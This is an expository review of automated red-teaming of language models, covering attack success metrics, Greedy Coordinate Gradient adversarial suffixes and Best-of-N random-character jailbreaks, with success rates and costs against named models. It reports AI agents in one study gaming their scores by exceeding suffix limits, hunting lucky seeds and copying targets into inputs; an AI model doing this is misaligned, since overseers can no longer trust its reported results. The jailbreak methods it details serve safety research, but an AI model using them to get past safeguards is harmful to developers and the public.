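# Controlled prompt edits for red-teaming language models

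## Red-teaming, prompt edits and how success is counted

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it under controlled conditions to find inputs that make it fail. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), describes the practice as simulating malicious scenarios to uncover weaknesses, and notes that the model's developer usually does the work. Red-teamers most often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to comply with requests its safety measures should have stopped.

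Developers pay people to search for such inputs by hand, but manual search scales badly. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that it cannot cover the full range of situations a model might encounter. Researchers have therefore automated the search, and two of their approaches are relevant here. One repeatedly makes small, specified changes to a request and counts how often the model fails. The other computes an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the attacker appends it to the request.

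### Tokens, safety training and refusal

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

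Red-teaming results depend on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, or very nearly. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. Under sampling, the model can refuse a prompt on the first try and comply with it on the fifth. Trivial-looking edits might also affect the answer because they change how the text is split into tokens. A common word in lower case is often a single token, while the same word in random capitals breaks into several fragments that rarely appeared side by side in the model's training data.

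A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer the model. Mazeika and colleagues note that this safety training often gives the model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This learned tendency makes refusals much more probable but does not necessarily reduce the probability of other answers to zero. It can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task.

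### Target model, judge and access

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure that nearly all these experiments share. An attacker starts with a request, called the base prompt, and changes it. The model under test, called the target model, responds to the changed prompt. A judge then scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the system prompt, temperature and answer length limit as part of the target, since changing any of them can change the result.

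The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The simplest rule counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which overcounts successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) records some responses that neither explicitly refuse nor qualify as successes. A model that misreads a garbled request and answers a different question would produce this kind of response.

Even careful judges apply different standards. Mazeika and colleagues count a response if the model exhibited the harmful behaviour or clearly tried to, so a malicious program full of bugs still counts, because they want the test to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, count any response that gives the user information relevant to the harmful request, even if it is incomplete. Judges also make plain mistakes, which badly bias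 some comparisons. As a basic precaution, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, always score the response against the original prompt, not the edited one. Otherwise, if an edit scrambled a dangerous request into a harmless one, a helpful answer to the harmless version could be wrongly counted as a failure of the model's safeguards.

What an attacker can do depends on access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Here, white-box means access to the model's weights and gradients, and black-box means access only to its inputs and outputs. Gradients let an attacker estimate which change to the input would make a chosen answer more probable. The suffix algorithm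 needs them, while random edits require only a way to send prompts. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker can also build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, which is called transfer if it succeeds.

### Edit operators

Vega and colleagues define an augmentation as a function that takes a prompt and returns a prompt. The term here is edit operator, and it helps to write out the settings:

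x′ = a(x; s, r)

Here x is the base prompt, a is the rule, s is the strength of the edit, r is the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and x′ is the changed prompt. The function that returns x unchanged is also an operator, and it supplies the baseline.

The operators of interest make small edits, but "small" is harder to define for text than for images. An attacker can alter an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, whereas any change to a sentence is visible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four limits on edits and illustrates them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the limit on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the limit on grammar. A version full of stray digits and symbols breaks the limit on overlap,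 which researchers can measure as edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the limit on suspicion, because a reader would suspect tampering.

These limits greatly change how many attacks count as successful. Morris and colleagues examined two published attacks that fooled text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. People rated whether the swaps preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one attack's rules on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

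Some limits on edits don't carry over to jailbreaks. An attacker typing into a chatbot has no human reader to deceive, so the prompt can look as odd as the attacker likes. But the edited prompt must still convey the original request. Hughes and colleagues chose the strengths of their operators by checking that people could still read the result with all of them applied together.

A controlled edit follows a known rule at a known strength, with the random seed recorded. Anyone can then reproduce the exact prompt or vary only the strength. Strength can be set as a probability per character or as a share of the prompt's length. Vega and colleagues mostly use a share, because a fixed number of changes may ruin a short prompt but have no effect on a long one. At a share of 0.1, a 200-character prompt receives 20 changes.

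The table applies three operators to a harmless request of 44 characters, "How do beekeepers collect honey from a hive?"

| Operator | Strength | Changed prompt | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | Each letter becomes a capital with probability 0.6, otherwise lower case | hOW Do BeEKEePErS COlLEcT HoNEy FRom a hIvE? | 23 |
| Character deletion | 5% of the characters, rounded down | How do bekeepers collect hney from a hive? | 2 |
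| Past tense | On or off | How did beekeepers collect honey from a hive? | 2 |

Random capitals change more than half of the characters but not the meaning. The change of tense has an edit distance of only 2, the same as the deletion, but it turns a question about current practice into one about history. Since an edit can be small by one measure but not by the other, a study has to state which measure it used.

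The operators also differ in how many prompts they can produce. Random capitals and random deletions give a new prompt for almost every seed, which allows thousands of attempts on one request. A change of tense gives one prompt, or a few if the wording can vary. A person or a language model also has to do the rewriting, and if a model does it, the model and its settings become part of the rule.

### The request sets

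Most of the studies draw their base prompts from one of two collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test adversarial suffixes, has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 involve an image. Experiments often use only part of a collection, and the percentages they report refer to that part. Hughes and colleagues, for example, used 159 requests from HarmBench.

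### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of base prompts for which the judge records a success. The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it sounds like the fraction of attacks that work, but researchers generally report the fraction of goals they reach. Suppose a red team makes 50 edits of each of 100 base prompts, and one edit of each prompt succeeds. Then 2% of the 5,000 attacks worked, but the ASR is 100%.

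The measure must therefore include the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of base prompts that succeed at least once in N attempts, and ASR@1 is the one-attempt rate. N is one way to state the attack's budget, which is the amount of queries, computation or money the attacker may use. Some studies require more than one success. Vega and colleagues make 25 attempts per prompt and count the prompt as successful only if the share of successful attempts exceeds a threshold, because a judge that sometimes mistakes a failed attempt for a success has 25 chances to do so.

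For a single prompt the arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent and p stays the same. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. For a hundred attempts, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can therefore expect to break a model that looks nearly safe in a single trial more often than not, just by trying a hundred times. The attempts have to differ, because under strictly greedy decoding an unedited prompt produces the same response every time, and random edits provide that variation.

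The formula holds for one prompt, and substituting a whole benchmark's ASR@1 for p can give estimates that are far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the model's input. The model tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since superseded. One strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. A uniform chance of 4.7% would have given 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred.

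The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt. ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the prompts, where p is each prompt's chance of success on one attempt. If 100 prompts each have a 1% chance, ASR@1 is 1% and ASR@100 is 63%. If 99 prompts never succeed and one always does, ASR@1 and ASR@100 are both 1%. An ASR@1 of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 from 1% to 63%, so a one-attempt rate alone can't be used to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Developers still differ in what they publish. In its mid-2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

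Zero successes in a hundred attempts cannot rule out a 3% success rate, because a prompt that works 3% of the time would fail in all hundred independent attempts about one time in twenty. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore gives an upper bound of 3.6% for success rates that it measured as zero.

### Three questions for every method

A single confirmed failure is enough to show that the method can find failures, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming aims only to show that a failure exists. A stricter test is whether the method finds failures that sending the unedited prompt the same number of times would not have found.

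A model should fail at a similar rate when the experiment is rerun with the same settings, and a result that matters beyond one laboratory should also appear with other requests and other models. Individual prompts can be unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had already worked once again at temperature 1, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of attack types or failure types that a test has reached. A high attack success rate (ASR) does not measure coverage. For example, a test could try ten thousand random capitalisations of a request without ever putting the request in the past tense. Coverage can be given as a percentage only after someone has listed the types to be tested.

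## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: suffixes found with the model's gradients

The best-known way to compute an adversarial suffix is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. The attacker appends filler tokens, such as exclamation marks, to the unchanged base prompt. A program then replaces these tokens one at a time, using the target model's gradients to choose the replacements, until the model answers a request it would normally refuse.

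### The target opening and the loss

A program can only optimise a number, and no simple formula measures how harmful an answer is. Zou and colleagues instead optimise the probability that the model begins its response by agreeing to help.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse every question about bees. For the base prompt "How do beekeepers collect honey from a hive?", the attacker would choose the target opening "Sure, here is how beekeepers collect honey from a hive" and look for a suffix that makes this opening likely. A model that starts its response this way tends to go on to answer the question.

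An opening that repeats the request avoids the problems of targeting a complete answer or only the word "Sure". A complete answer would require the model to match one wording when many others would do. With only "Sure" as the target, the search might settle on a suffix that cancels the request, such as Zou and colleagues' example, "Nevermind, tell me a joke".

Write x for the base prompt, u for the suffix and y₁, y₂, …, y_H for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

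L(u) = −[log p(y₁ | x, u) + log p(y₂ | x, u, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, u, y₁, …, y_(H−1))]

*Claudini* (2026), a later paper on the same family of attacks, calls this the token-forcing loss. Suppose the model in the example gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and gives the rest of the opening a probability of 0.5 after "Sure". The whole opening then has a probability of 0.0005 and a loss of 7.6, using natural logarithms. A swap that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.01 lowers the loss to 5.3. The model would still refuse almost every time, so a judge that records only success or failure would give the same result before and after the swap, but the lower loss shows that the swap helped.

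A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, since a model can say "Sure" and then refuse. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed opening with a classifier's score of the model's actual responses. This can increase the time per step to 13.2 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for plain GCG.

### One step of the search

A 20-token suffix has 600,000 possible single-token swaps if the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Running the model on all of them at each step would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the choice.

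A model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which that token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model's arithmetic also works on fractions, so the program can calculate how the loss would change if any one of the zeros rose slightly. A single backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input, gives this figure for all 600,000 swaps. The figures only estimate the effect of a swap, because a real swap moves an entry from 0 to 1 and the loss doesn't change in a straight line.

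For each of the 20 positions, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, applies each to a separate copy of the suffix, and runs the model forwards on every copy to get the exact loss. It then keeps the copy with the lowest loss for the next step. Even the best of the 512 can be worse than the suffix it replaces, so the loss sometimes rises. A standard run has 500 steps.

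In the method's name, "coordinate" refers to one position in the suffix, and "greedy" means that the search takes the best available swap without looking ahead. AutoPrompt, an earlier and otherwise very similar method, picks one position in advance at each step and tries swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of trials and used them to try to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, reproduce harmful strings word for word. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%.

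An attacker usually has to send text, not tokens. The target's tokenizer may then split the suffix differently, so the model receives a token sequence that the attack didn't optimise. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) therefore reject any swap that produces a suffix whose tokens change when converted to text and back.

The same procedure can produce one suffix for many requests. It sums the losses and gradients over several base prompts and adds a new prompt only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also sum the losses of several models if they share a tokenizer.

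### The cost of a run

Testing the swaps in a standard run takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes. Computing the gradients takes another 500 forward and 500 backward passes.

*Claudini* gives a rule for converting passes into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A forward pass takes two FLOPs per model parameter per token, and a backward pass takes four. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens of text, one forward pass takes 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs and the whole run takes about 3.6 × 10^17. The backward passes make up less than 1% of the total, and nearly all the computation goes into checking candidate swaps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds a similar result with a smaller batch of 128. For large models, raising or lowering the assumed FLOPs for a backward pass by a third changes the total for a step by only 1%.

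Running times vary with the hardware and the code. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports about 12 hours for 500 steps on two A100 graphics processors. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports 1.3 seconds per step on a newer H100, using code that reuses the computation for the unchanged start of the prompt. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes.

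Optimizing one suffix for 25 requests takes up to 25 forward passes per trial, or up to 6.4 million in total. Running the optimization separately for each request would take the same number, but the attacker can use the shared suffix on new requests without further optimization.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is harder to jailbreak. Both models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

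| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a harmful string exactly | 88% | 57% |
| Separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 99% | 56% |
| One shared suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | 100% | 88% |
| The same shared suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

On Llama-2, the shared suffix worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, while suffixes tailored to individual requests worked on 56%. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later found some suffixes that failed on the request they were tailored to but succeeded on others.

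### Why replications disagree

Other researchers have had much less success with GCG on the same model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, collected the published success rates for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench. Zou and colleagues report the highest rate, 88%. Guo and colleagues report 68%, Liu and colleagues 43%, Zhu and colleagues 33%, and Paulus and colleagues 23.7%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think randomness in the algorithm is the likely cause of the differences.

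Some of the spread may come from comparing different experiments. The 88% is the success rate of a shared suffix on the 25 requests used to build it (22 successes). A laboratory that optimised a separate suffix for each request should compare its result with 56%, though 23.7% would still be less than half of that.

Randomness could explain more of the gap when all prompts share one suffix than when each has its own. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG ten times on each prompt with different random seeds, using three newer models, and report standard deviations of only 2 to 5 percentage points. When every prompt has its own suffix, differences in suffix strength largely average out over the whole set. With a shared suffix they don't, and suffixes vary a great deal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention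 Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 GCG suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B, each optimised on one AdvBench request. Most also worked on at least a few other requests, but some were far stronger than others. A laboratory that happened to get a weak shared suffix would report a low rate for the entire benchmark.

Studies also differ in how they judge success, and early GCG studies often did so by searching the output for refusal phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "Hello!" and "illegal". Under this test, rambling nonsense without these phrases counts as a success, while a full answer that mentions that the activity is illegal counts as a failure.

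### Model size, coding prompts and a stricter judge

Tan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects an attack's score. They scored the same attacks in two ways, by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o assess whether the responses were harmful. They used AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests that GPT-4o had written.

| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
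|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 93.3% | 68.7% | – |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Coding | Refusal phrases | 92.7% | 80.6% | – |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the success rate for each of the two small models was about 30 percentage points lower with the stricter judge. The phrase list didn't work for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's reasoning text rarely included a stock refusal. The choice of judge can also make a new method look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse swap to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by the phrase list, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o was the judge.

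The success rate fell as the models got larger, and Tan and colleagues suggest that a larger model's loss is harder to minimise. But they tested only three models, each from a different developer, and safety training may matter as much as size. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) compared 13 open models. Models trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements of which response is better, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimised directly on them. Models whose safety training was only fine-tuning refused many unsafe requests but were highly vulnerable to suffixes.

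The small budget may also have lowered the success rate for GPT-OSS-20B. To save computation, Tan and colleagues ran 200 steps with batches of 100, which gives 20,000 trials instead of 256,000. In *Claudini*, an improved version of GCG succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, another OpenAI model of the same size, although the aim was to fool a safety classifier rather than extract a harmful answer.

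But more steps don't always help. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests GCG on models trained to resist prompt injection. Standard GCG failed on most samples, even when allowed thousands of steps on each. A variant called Checkpoint-GCG, which also attacks intermediate versions of the model saved during the defence's training, succeeded much more often within the same number of steps, and almost half of its successes took fewer than 1,000. The standard search had missed suffixes that worked, so a failed GCG run is weak evidence that a model is safe.

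Coding prompts were clearly more vulnerable than the other set on two of the three models, but the two sets gave nearly the same rates on Qwen. Tan and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they describe coding prompts as more vulnerable across all model sizes. They think models recognise harmful intent less reliably in code, which is plausible, but the two sets also differ in who wrote them and how.

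### Transfer to other models

To measure transfer, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to optimise suffixes on Vicuna models, in one case adding the related Guanaco models. They then tested these suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests.

| Target model | Request alone | One suffix (Vicuna and Guanaco) | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
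| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, each request had up to four attempts, and PaLM-2 also produced eight responses per prompt, any of which could count as a success. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on responses from ChatGPT. Optimising for longer didn't always improve transfer. In one run, transfer rose during the first half and then declined, probably because the suffix became too specific to the models used to build it.

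Later measurements found much lower success rates on GPT models. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports that suffixes from default GCG succeeded on 6% and 12% of requests for two later versions of GPT-3.5, and on none for GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so OpenAI may have trained its later models to resist such suffixes. The two studies also used different sets of requests, which could explain some of the drop.

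An attacker can make up for much of the low success rate of single suffixes by trying more of them. A GCG run tests hundreds of thousands of candidates and normally keeps one. When AmpleGCG kept 140, the success rate quadrupled. AmpleGCG also trained a language model on successful suffixes to write new ones, which reached a success rate of nearly 100% on the newer version of GPT-3.5. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) did something similar with a much smaller generator, trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes from three open models. It succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o. These are ASR@N figures, so they don't contradict the low rates for single suffixes. Both target models are also old. Hofer and colleagues tested more recent models and found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

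Transfer is unreliable between open models as well, as Meade and colleagues found with their 13. Ball and colleagues looked for the reasons by generating 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four open models. Their analysis relies on a refusal direction inside the model. They take the average of the model's internal activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a vector, v. Adding v to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, and subtracting it from those for a harmful request makes refusal less likely. If a is the activation vector for a request alone and a′ is the vector for the same request with a suffix, the effect of the suffix along this direction is:

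push = a · v − a′ · v

Suffixes with a large push were the most likely to work on other requests. Requests whose activations initially pointed less strongly along v were the easiest to break. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. An attacker might therefore do better to build suffixes on an open model that is hard to break.

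### Optimisers designed by AI agents

Researchers have published dozens of variants of GCG and related methods. *Claudini* tests whether AI agents can design better ones. The agents started with code and results for 33 existing methods and a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. In each round, an agent proposed an optimiser, wrote the code, ran it to search for suffixes, and used the result to decide what to try next.

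The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the suffix made the model label a harmful message as safe. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 developed its methods on a single request, with 10^15 FLOPs per attack. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per attack. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of these requests. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that reached 75% and 80%.

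In the second experiment, the agents had to make three small models output sequences of ten random tokens, with a budget of 10^17 FLOPs. A random target has no meaning for an optimiser to exploit, so the task measures only how well the optimiser searches. The researchers then used the resulting methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. Each attack had to make the model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. With 10^18 FLOPs per attack, the best new methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method with automatically tuned settings. By the FLOP rule above, this budget allows about 70,000 forward passes on 100 tokens each, far fewer than a standard GCG run makes on a 7-billion-parameter model.

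The improvement did not extend to every model. On new random targets, the two best agent-designed methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from the literature. But on Llama-2-7B, the subject of the conflicting replications, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, higher than the 4.15 for plain GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG.

The agents depended heavily on earlier work. When the researchers withheld the library and gave them only GCG and internet access, the best loss on the development targets worsened from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Opus found one published improvement online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Even with the library, most progress came from combining and tuning known techniques. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get the search moving again when it was stuck.

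The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each optimization from the previous best suffix. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the random target into the starting input, and the researchers told it to stop. Anyone who automates red-teaming this way needs test requests that the agents can't see.

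### What gradients buy and what they cost

Gradient attacks give anyone with a model's weights, including its developer, a demanding test of that one model. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* recommends them because they let a developer test a defence without guessing which tricks future attackers will use. *Claudini* goes further and proposes agent-designed attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

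But white-box access does not always produce the stronger attack. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes attacks, reads the target's responses and revises. The target was Qwen3-4B acting as an agent with tools such as email and banking, and a program checked whether it had carried out the attacker's instruction. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rate to its search being unstable at practical compute budgets. TAP also used GPT-5, a far more capable model than the target, so gradients were not the only difference. Researchers also disagree about whether GCG outperforms repeated random edits when both use the same amount of compute.

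GCG is slower and more expensive than black-box methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that PAIR, a simpler relative of TAP, found a successful jailbreak in an average of 34 seconds for about three cents, while GCG needed specialised hardware and much more time.

The suffixes are also easy to detect, because they usually look like gibberish. A filter can use a language model to calculate a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, and block prompts that score too high. *AmpleGCG* reports that such a filter cut GCG's success rate to zero. AutoDAN, which produces more natural text, still succeeded 42% of the time. The generator trained on GCG suffixes reached 80%, but only after the researchers repeated the original request within the prompt, which lowers the perplexity. COLD-Attack, another gradient method, searches for readable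 text from the start.

By design, Greedy Coordinate Gradient covers few of the possible attacks. Each run targets one opening for the model's response and returns one suffix, although Rajput and Subramanyam point out that many other suffixes would work. Even thousands of runs produce examples of only one type of attack.

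## Best-of-N: random character edits repeated up to 10,000 times

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker makes random changes to the characters of a request, sends the result to the target model, and repeats this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer. The method needs neither gradients nor a carefully designed prompt. Hughes and colleagues published it with their code in December 2024, after disclosing it to other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

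### The algorithm

Each attempt starts from the original request and applies three edit operators in turn. The table shows one possible result for a harmless request.

| Operator | Rule | Prompt after this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | How do beekeepers collect honey from a hive? |
| Scrambling | In words longer than three characters, shuffle everything between the first and last character, with probability 0.6 | How do bpekeerees cloelct hnoey from a hive? |
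| Random capitals | Switch each letter between lower case and capital, with probability 0.6 | hOW Do BPeKEErEeS CLoELcT HnOEy FRoM a HIvE? |
| Character noise | Move each character one place up or down in the ASCII code, with probability 0.06 | hOX Do BPeKEErEeS CLoELcS HnOEz FRoM a HIvE? |

ASCII is a standard numbering of keyboard characters, so noise can turn a T into an S or a U. Hughes and colleagues gave noise a low probability because it quickly makes a prompt unreadable. On average, noise changes two or three characters in a 44-character prompt.

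A program sends the edited prompt to the target model, and GPT-4o judges the response using HarmBench's grading instructions. If the attempt fails, the program makes new random edits to the original request. No attempt builds on an earlier one, so an attacker can run thousands at once.

A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand is almost certain to record a false success in 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore discarded short responses, responses that mostly repeated the request, and responses in which the model tried to decode the edited text instead of answering. They then reviewed every remaining flagged response by hand. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses to each unedited request and found that the success rate depended heavily on the judge. Keyword matching gave 100%, and a language model applying a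 stricter standard gave 50%.

### Success rates and costs

The main experiment tested eight text models on 159 HarmBench requests, at temperature 1 and with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the results are historical. The table lists the six models for which Hughes and colleagues published costs, including the cost of running the judge.

| Target model | ASR@100 | Cost | ASR@10,000 | Cost |
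|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

When each request was sent once without edits, one of 159 (0.6%) succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, since an attacker would do the same. The other two targets were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests against the ordinary version and 52% against a version with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content.

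Most of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first hundred attempts. Raising the success rate on GPT-4o from 49% to 89% took a hundred times as many attempts. The rate rose smoothly with N, roughly following a power law that researchers have since used for forecasting.

The rates for smaller N are estimates from the same runs. Hughes and colleagues simulated 100 runs by drawing each request's recorded attempts in random order, and averaged the results. But each original run stopped at its first success, so a request that took 200 attempts to break has a record of 199 failures and one success. In half of the simulated runs, that success falls within the first 100 attempts. This probably makes the attack look faster than it was, so the 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at N = 100 may be too high. The rates at N = 10,000 don't have this problem. If anything, they are too low, because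 a run that stopped on a false success counted as a failure after the manual review and never resumed.

The method also works on images and speech, with different edits. For images, the program writes the request in a random font, size, colour and position. For speech, it varies features such as speed, pitch and background noise. With 7,200 attempts, the success rate on GPT-4o was 87% for text and 56% for images, and about 71% for speech on the model's voice version.

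### Edited prompts compared with plain resampling

Some requests succeed through repeated sampling alone. To measure how much the edits add, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request unedited 500 times at temperature 1.

With 500 edited prompts, the success rate was 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.5 times the rate without edits. For the other two models in the main comparison, the paper's text lists 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its cost table lists 66% on GPT-4o and 57% on Claude. The two names are probably swapped in the text. If so, the edits raised the rate on Claude from about 2.5% to 56%, a 22-fold increase, and on GPT-4o from about 19% to 68%.

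A second comparison removed the randomness of sampling instead, by setting the temperature to 0. Unedited requests then gained almost nothing from 500 attempts, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Edited prompts still worked well, though their final success rate was lower than at temperature 1, by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On most of the models, the edits account for far more of the effect than sampling does.

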